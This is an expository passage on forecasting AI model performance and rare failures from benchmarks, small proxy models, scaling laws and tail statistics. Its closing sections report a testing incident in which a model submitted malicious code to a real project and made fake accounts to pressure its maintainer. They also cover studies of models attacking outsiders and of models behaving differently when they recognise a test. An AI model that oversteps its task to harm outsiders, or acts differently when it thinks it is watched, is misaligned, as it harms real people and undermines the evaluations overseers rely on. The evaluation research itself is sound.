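The error varied about 40-fold between models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for causes by comparing models and benchmarks, and by removing data and repeating the predictions. Errors were larger for benchmarks with a wide spread of scores or few known results, and for models that were weaker, lacked step-by-step reasoning or had few known scores. Removing similar models or closely correlated benchmarks made predictions worse, as did learning only from the oldest third of the models. Removing all other benchmarks on the same subject had no detectable effect, so the program seems to rely on correlations rather than subject matter.

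Of the 132 benchmarks that could be compared, 127 had a correlation of at least 0.85 in absolute value with another benchmark. The weakest match was for a suite of safety tests, which correlated most strongly with HumanEval, a programming test, at 0.62. A developer who skipped that suite and relied on the other scores would therefore be using the table where it is least informative.

Some of the high correlations also arise only because the sample is small. Scores on GDPval, which tests professional tasks, and WideSearch, which tests web research, have a correlation of 0.99, but only five models have scores on both. All five are leading models, and the more capable ones do better on both tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that this does not mean that one skill predicts the other.

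### Low rank and the reduced basis method

A model's scores on all 133 benchmarks, written as one vector, play the same role as the vector of temperatures for the heated plate. The scores of earlier models are the snapshots. In both cases, a few patterns taken from the snapshots describe the other vectors well. Low rank therefore corresponds to a small Kolmogorov $N$-width. However, the $N$-width limits the worst error over every permitted input, while the evidence for two factors concerns average variation among existing models.

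Choosing probe benchmarks is like choosing snapshots, since both mean deciding which few computations to run in full. Greedy selection works for both, and for the plate it relies on the error bound. BenchPress has no such bound, so it can compare candidate probes only by checking predictions against scores already measured.

The reduced basis method gets the weights of its patterns from the equation, whereas BenchPress needs new measurements, the model's probe scores. BenchPress also has no equivalent of the residual, because no known equation relates a predicted score, such as 62 on a coding test, to the model's other scores. The network's parameters determine the true score, but computing it from them means running the test.

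### Whether low rank can replace the equation

Low rank is itself a kind of equation, because it rules out most combinations of scores. Suppose every earlier model followed a pattern with two numbers, a general level $g$ and a leaning towards mathematics $h$:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | $g + h$ |
| Science | $g$ |
| Coding | $g - h$ |
| Following instructions | $g - 10$ |

A new model scores 90 in mathematics, 80 in science and 70 in coding. These scores fit $g = 80$ and $h = 10$ exactly, so the pattern predicts 70 for following instructions. If the model had scored 60 in science instead, no values of $g$ and $h$ would fit exactly, and the closest fit would miss the three scores by about 7, 13 and 7 points. This misfit is similar to a residual, since the developer can compute it without running the fourth test, and it shows that the model is unusual.

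But suppose the developer trained the first model heavily on reasoning problems and neglected everything else, so that its true score for following instructions is 40. The misfit on the three probe scores is still zero, but the prediction is wrong by 30 points.

In the reduced basis method, every error leaves a residual when the stability constant $\alpha$ is positive. When benchmark scores are predicted from a few tests, an error on a test outside the probes leaves no misfit, so the corresponding $\alpha$ is zero, as it is for a spring driven at its natural frequency. Running more probes helps to detect unusual models, but an error confined to the remaining tests still leaves no misfit.

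A guarantee that every model follows the pattern to within 5 points on every test would give a real bound. The average of the three probe scores would then be within 5 points of $g$, and the fourth score could differ from $g - 10$ by up to another 5, so the prediction would be off by at most 10 points. But the guarantee is hard to justify. For the heated plate, the equation applies to every permitted conductivity, whether or not anyone has tried it. The pattern in benchmark scores summarizes the models that companies have built so far, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe it as a property of their current data rather than a guarantee about future releases.

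Tests on unusual models give mixed results. Maia Polo and colleagues collected 40 models specialized in areas such as code, biology and finance, which are likely to be strong in some MMLU subjects and weak in others. Item response theory was only slightly less accurate on these models. A simpler method, which groups questions by which earlier models answered them correctly, did noticeably worse. So a method that describes abilities well can sometimes predict the scores of unusual models, at least when the 100 questions cover the same subjects as the full exam.

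In the test with later releases, BenchPress had its largest median error on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 7.5 points with five known scores. This model is also the most extreme on the second factor. Claude Opus 4 is near the same extreme but had a median error of only 3.3 points, perhaps because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in the table by then. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say their program cannot reliably predict a model with no close neighbour. Smola found that predictions for a family of related models were usually worse when the table contained no other member of that family.

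Low-rank completion, one of the 11 methods Zhang and colleagues compared, is the most direct test of low rank as a constraint. It assumes that a few patterns account for the results of all models on all questions. It was more accurate than plain sampling for new models similar to the old ones. For stronger models, its average error was 14.9 points, the second largest in the comparison, even though each new model had answered 50 questions.

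In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) predicted each system's accuracy from two general factors, then added an estimate by Claude Opus 5.5, which received a short description of the system and some sample questions. Adding the estimate cut the squared error by 42 per cent. If two factors fixed every score apart from noise, information from outside the table of scores could not have improved the predictions. The improvement is only moderate evidence that two factors are not enough, because the data were sparse and the two-factor predictions explained 22 per cent of the differences between systems. Claude may also have recalled published results. On benchmarks released after its training data ended, its ranking of systems was little better than ranking them by release date.

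Developers can also change the pattern themselves. A company that knows the five probe benchmarks can train its next model to do well on them, which would raise the probe scores without a matching rise elsewhere and make the predictions too high. A plate does not have this problem, because its conductivity does not depend on which snapshots an engineer chose. Smola warns that relying on a small selection of benchmarks could encourage this kind of training and recommends running the full set periodically.

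## Small models and short trials as stand-ins for a deployed system

Someone who predicts a missing benchmark score already has the full model and could run the test. Developers also make predictions when they can't run the test. Before training a large model, they have only smaller ones to go by. Before releasing it, they can try it on thousands of inputs, but users will send it millions or billions, some of which may trigger behaviour that never appeared in a trial.

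### Choosing training data with small models

Developers often use small models to choose training text. Heineman and colleagues tested how well small models' ranking of 25 text collections carried over to larger models. They measured decision accuracy, the share of pairs of collections for which the small and large models agree on which is better. Random guessing would get about half of the 300 pairs right.

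They calculated this, as well as the error in scaling-law predictions for a 13-billion-parameter model from models of up to 1 billion parameters. They did both calculations once with each test's usual score and once with bits per byte, which is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer using the model's probabilities, divided by the answer's length in bytes. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of one in a million does better on this measure than a model that gives it one in a billion, although both would almost certainly fail the question.

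| Test | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte | Error at 13 billion, usual score | Error at 13 billion, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.0% | 92.0% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 74.3% | 95.3% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 68.3% | 95.3% | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 51.0% | 90.0% | 11.9% | 1.9% |
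| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.0% | 76.7% | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 59.7% | 61.7% | 7.6% | 27.8% |

The decision accuracies are for models with 150 million parameters standing in for models with 1 billion. On the two mathematics tests, ranking the collections by the small models' usual scores was no more accurate than chance.

Heineman and colleagues explain the differences with a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the largest gap between models' scores divided by the random variation in one model's score near the end of training. Across a standard group of tests, this ratio accounts for about 63 per cent of the variation in decision accuracy. For Minerva MATH, the ratio is 1.9 with the usual score and 88.6 with bits per byte.

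Bits per byte isn't always better, as the error for SQuAD shows. A good forecast of the large model's bits per byte also doesn't give the developer the share of problems the model will solve, and converting one into the other adds more error.

### Abilities that small models lack

Small models' scores are least informative when the models can hardly do the task. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) followed models of several sizes through training on the same text. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy fluctuated and drifted downward, while larger models improved steadily. They note that reasoning abilities often appear reliably only in models with more than 7 billion parameters.

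Scoring only final answers can make such an ability seem to appear suddenly. If a problem takes 20 correct steps and a model gets each step right 70 per cent of the time, independently, it solves 0.08 per cent of the problems. At 90 per cent per step it solves 12 per cent, and at 98 per cent it solves 67 per cent. Gradual progress on each step therefore produces a score that stays near zero and then rises rapidly. The developer can't tell from the first score how far along this curve a larger model will be.

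Koh and colleagues' method, rBridge, measures a small model's progress on the steps of a solution. It gives the small model a worked solution written by a leading model and records the probability the small model assigns to each token. Tokens on which the leading model was confident count for more, which is meant to favour the reasoning over the formatting. Using models with under 100 million parameters, rBridge correctly ranked the two training datasets in 80.8 per cent of pairs for a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

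Koh and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter model to predict the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter one. They compared the two at 15 stages of training, fitted a curve to some of the stages, and used it to predict the large model's accuracy at the others. The average error over six tests was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 3.7 when they used the small model's own accuracy as the prediction. But fitting the curve requires results from the large model, so the developer must already have trained one.

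They then used a curve fitted on one collection of training text to predict five scores for a model with 7 billion parameters trained on another. Four predictions were within 1.5 points of the true score, but this is less impressive than it looks, because three of those four true scores were below 10 per cent. On the fifth test, CommonsenseQA, which measures everyday knowledge, the prediction was 54.3 per cent and the true score was 44.6.

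rBridge does much worse at comparing models from different families. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, used it to rank 18 models from six families on difficult reasoning tests. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was only 0.33. A weighted combination of 80 measures, also based on worked solutions, reached 0.81 on tests that played no part in choosing the weights. However, choosing the weights required results for some of the models on four other tests.

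### Curves beyond the fitted range

Scaling laws are most reliable for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts new text from the same source as its training data. The best-known formula, called Chinchilla, is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the amount of training data. The loss $E$ remains however large both become, and the other constants come from fitting small training runs.

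Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, tested how well six such formulas extrapolate. They fitted each one to the runs in a collection that used less computation, then predicted the loss of the runs that used the most, roughly the top tenth. On five published collections of language-model runs, the typical error of the Chinchilla formula ranged from 2 to 10 per cent, and that of their own formula, which also allows for overfitting and repeated data, from 0.5 to 6 per cent.

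Bryant and Liu's formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 extrapolation tests, but not on small transformers that they had trained on children's stories, where its typical error was around 20 per cent and an older formula's was about 8 per cent. In response, they describe a conformal method for attaching an uncertainty to any fitted formula. The ordinary conformal guarantee would not apply to such an extrapolation, because the largest runs do not come from the same distribution as the smaller ones. They also limit their claims to loss on familiar kinds of text, which excludes task scores and newly emerging abilities.

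Patel and colleagues used the first 80,000 training steps of a 7-billion-parameter model to directly extrapolate its accuracy on ten tests to 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as much training. The average error was 5.5 percentage points for a curve based on the amount of training, 5.9 for one based on the loss, and 2.4 for one based on a measure of how well the model predicted worked solutions.

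On HellaSwag, all three curves fitted the early results well, each accounting for more than 90 per cent of the variation. But at the end of training, the curve based on loss was off by 9.4 points, while the one based on worked solutions was off by 0.3. The quality of the early fit therefore could not be used to tell which curve would stay accurate beyond the tested range. The worked-solution curve was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests. On OpenBookQA, a science test, it was off by 6.9 points, while the curve based on the amount of training was almost exact. Patel and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues, which found that only a minority of scaling laws for task scores extrapolate reliably.

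### Forecasting rare behaviour

Even a trial of the finished model may be too short to contain a rare failure. By the rule of three, 1,000 queries without a failure are compatible with a rate of 3,000 failures in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each query by measuring the probability of failure instead of recording only whether a failure occurred.

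The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The developer can estimate it by sampling many answers. For one specified answer, a single pass through the model gives the probability of each token, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 looks harmless in an ordinary test but has a measurable elicitation probability.

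Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. The forecast assumes that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

with constants $C$ and $k$ that the developer estimates from the ten highest probabilities in the trial. For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one query in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. In powers of ten, $-\log Q$ has fallen from 4 to 3, a drop of a quarter. The formula then predicts another drop of a quarter each time $n$ grows tenfold:

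| Queries | $-\log_{10} Q$ | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 1 in 49 |

The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which a suitably transformed elicitation probability rises linearly with $\log n$. They also assume that trial queries and users' queries come from the same distribution.

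Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote the queries, which were put to two versions of Claude and their counterparts before fine-tuning. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities. In one comparison that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

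The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The forecasts were also too low a third of the time, so they are estimates rather than upper limits.

### Later tests of the tail assumption

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) examines both assumptions. The straight line is wrong for several common distributions, including the normal distribution and any distribution with a fixed maximum. On a set of natural prompts, the highest scores in the simulated deployment lay above the line, so the forecast was too low.

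The second assumption can fail even when the trial is a random sample. One kind of request might make up one query in 10,000 and be far more dangerous than the rest. A trial of 1,000 queries would have less than a 10 per cent chance of including such a request, while a deployment of 100,000 queries would contain about ten. If the trial includes none, its ten highest probabilities all come from ordinary requests, and extending the line through them gives no warning of the dangerous ones.

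*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports better results with a related method. It uses 309 questions with 25 paraphrases each, and puts 30 per cent of the 7,725 queries in the trial and the rest in the simulated deployment. Estimates from the trial successfully modelled the risk in the deployment. But the deployment was only about 2.3 times as large as the trial, so the extrapolation was much easier than one from 900 queries to 90,000. If the trial and the deployment included paraphrases of the same questions, the deployment also contained few new kinds of request.

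When failures are fairly common, a developer can count them. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) grades the severity of models' errors and converts the counts into rates per million queries. At a severity of 3 or more, its threshold for a catastrophic error, Qwen3-Next-80B and Llama-4-Maverick made about 3,000 errors per million. Two much smaller models made between 53,000 and 63,000. Even the lower rate is 0.3 per cent, so a test of a few thousand questions contains several such errors. *ERRORQUAKE* also fits a curve to the distribution of severity, but warns against treating the curve as a calibrated way to extrapolate.

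### Models that recognise a test

All these forecasts assume that the model behaves in the trial as it would in use, which can fail to hold if the model can tell the two apart. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, led to unusually detailed evidence on this point.

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing models on a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access and with some safety filters turned off. According to its *Incident Report*, models took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these 10 runs to its model Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

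To find out how common this behaviour was, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, built 100 simulated scenarios. Each gave a model a cybersecurity task with a stated target and a history of failed attempts, and offered a chance to attack someone outside the task. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to that outsider. They also read the models' written reasoning in the other runs to see why the attack had stopped:

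| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
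| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. They also wrote much more often in their reasoning that the task might be a test of alignment, meaning whether the model stays within its instructions. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they cannot confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the drop.

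The newer models attacked less in these scenarios. They may have held back because they recognised the test, but better training could also produce both more restraint and more comments about tests. The results don't show that the newer models would attack in real use, and they can't provide an attack rate for situations that don't look like tests.

Tests provide less evidence about a model's behaviour when the model recognises them. Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of runs as tests and never attacks in those. If its attack rate in the other runs is $b$, the observed rate is $(1-r)\,b$. With $r = 0.9$, an observed rate of 1 per cent means that $b$ is 10 per cent. If there are no attacks in 100 runs and the model recognised 90 of them, only the other ten are informative, and they can only put $b$ below 26 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Adding more runs of the same kind helps slowly,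 and it doesn't help at all if the model recognises every run. The calculation also requires knowing $r$, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Suspicion can also raise the measured rate. A model that treats its surroundings as simulated may attack because nobody would suffer. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, so its measured rate of 32 per cent may not match its behaviour on the real internet. But Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model treats its surroundings as simulated. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated, but they were real people.

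The zero for GPT-5.5 also might not hold for a more capable successor or an easier target, because the model's reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of carrying out the attack. Opus 4.8 often reached the limit on how much text it could process, so longer trials might have raised its rate.

Asking a model what it would be wrong to do takes less work than running a long simulation, but the answers predicted behaviour poorly. Järviniemi and colleagues edited Mythos 5's summary of the original incident, adding as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With more evidence, the model more often answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person, but when it resumed the task with all 16 pieces, it continued the attack in every run. After a further edit explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in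 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm.

### What official and company rules accept

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The version published in July 2025 lets a developer rely partly on an earlier model's assessment if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" with respect to a particular risk. The earlier model must have passed the code's full risk assessment or been on the market before the code appeared, and the developer must know enough about that model's design, abilities and safeguards.

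The new model then has to meet three conditions. Its scores on short benchmarks of the relevant abilities must be at most negligibly higher than the earlier model's. The developer must foresee no materially different way it could cause the harm. There must also be no known difference between the models that is likely to increase the risk. If the new model meets these conditions, the developer doesn't have to arrange an independent outside evaluation for that risk.

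The code calls for a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error and missing information, but it does not specify a size or confidence level. Benchmark scores are also a limited guide to behaviour. In the institute's scenarios, Mythos 5 had an attack rate of 60 per cent, while Mythos 5.1, a version of the same model, had a rate of 0.3 per cent. A later version could instead be riskier by as much.

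The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses automated tests as proxies for dangerous capabilities. For each test, OpenAI chooses in advance a score indicating that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Slower investigations, such as testing by human experts, provide further evidence. The framework does not require OpenAI to state how often the automated tests would miss a model that had reached the threshold.

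Neither text, in these versions, requires a quantified error for the proxy. Measuring that error would be difficult because there are few models to compare. If an automated test and a full expert investigation had reached the same conclusion on each of 20 earlier models, the upper limit on their disagreement rate would still be 14 per cent. That limit would apply only to models drawn at random from the same population, and a developer usually needs the answer for a model more capable than any of the 20.
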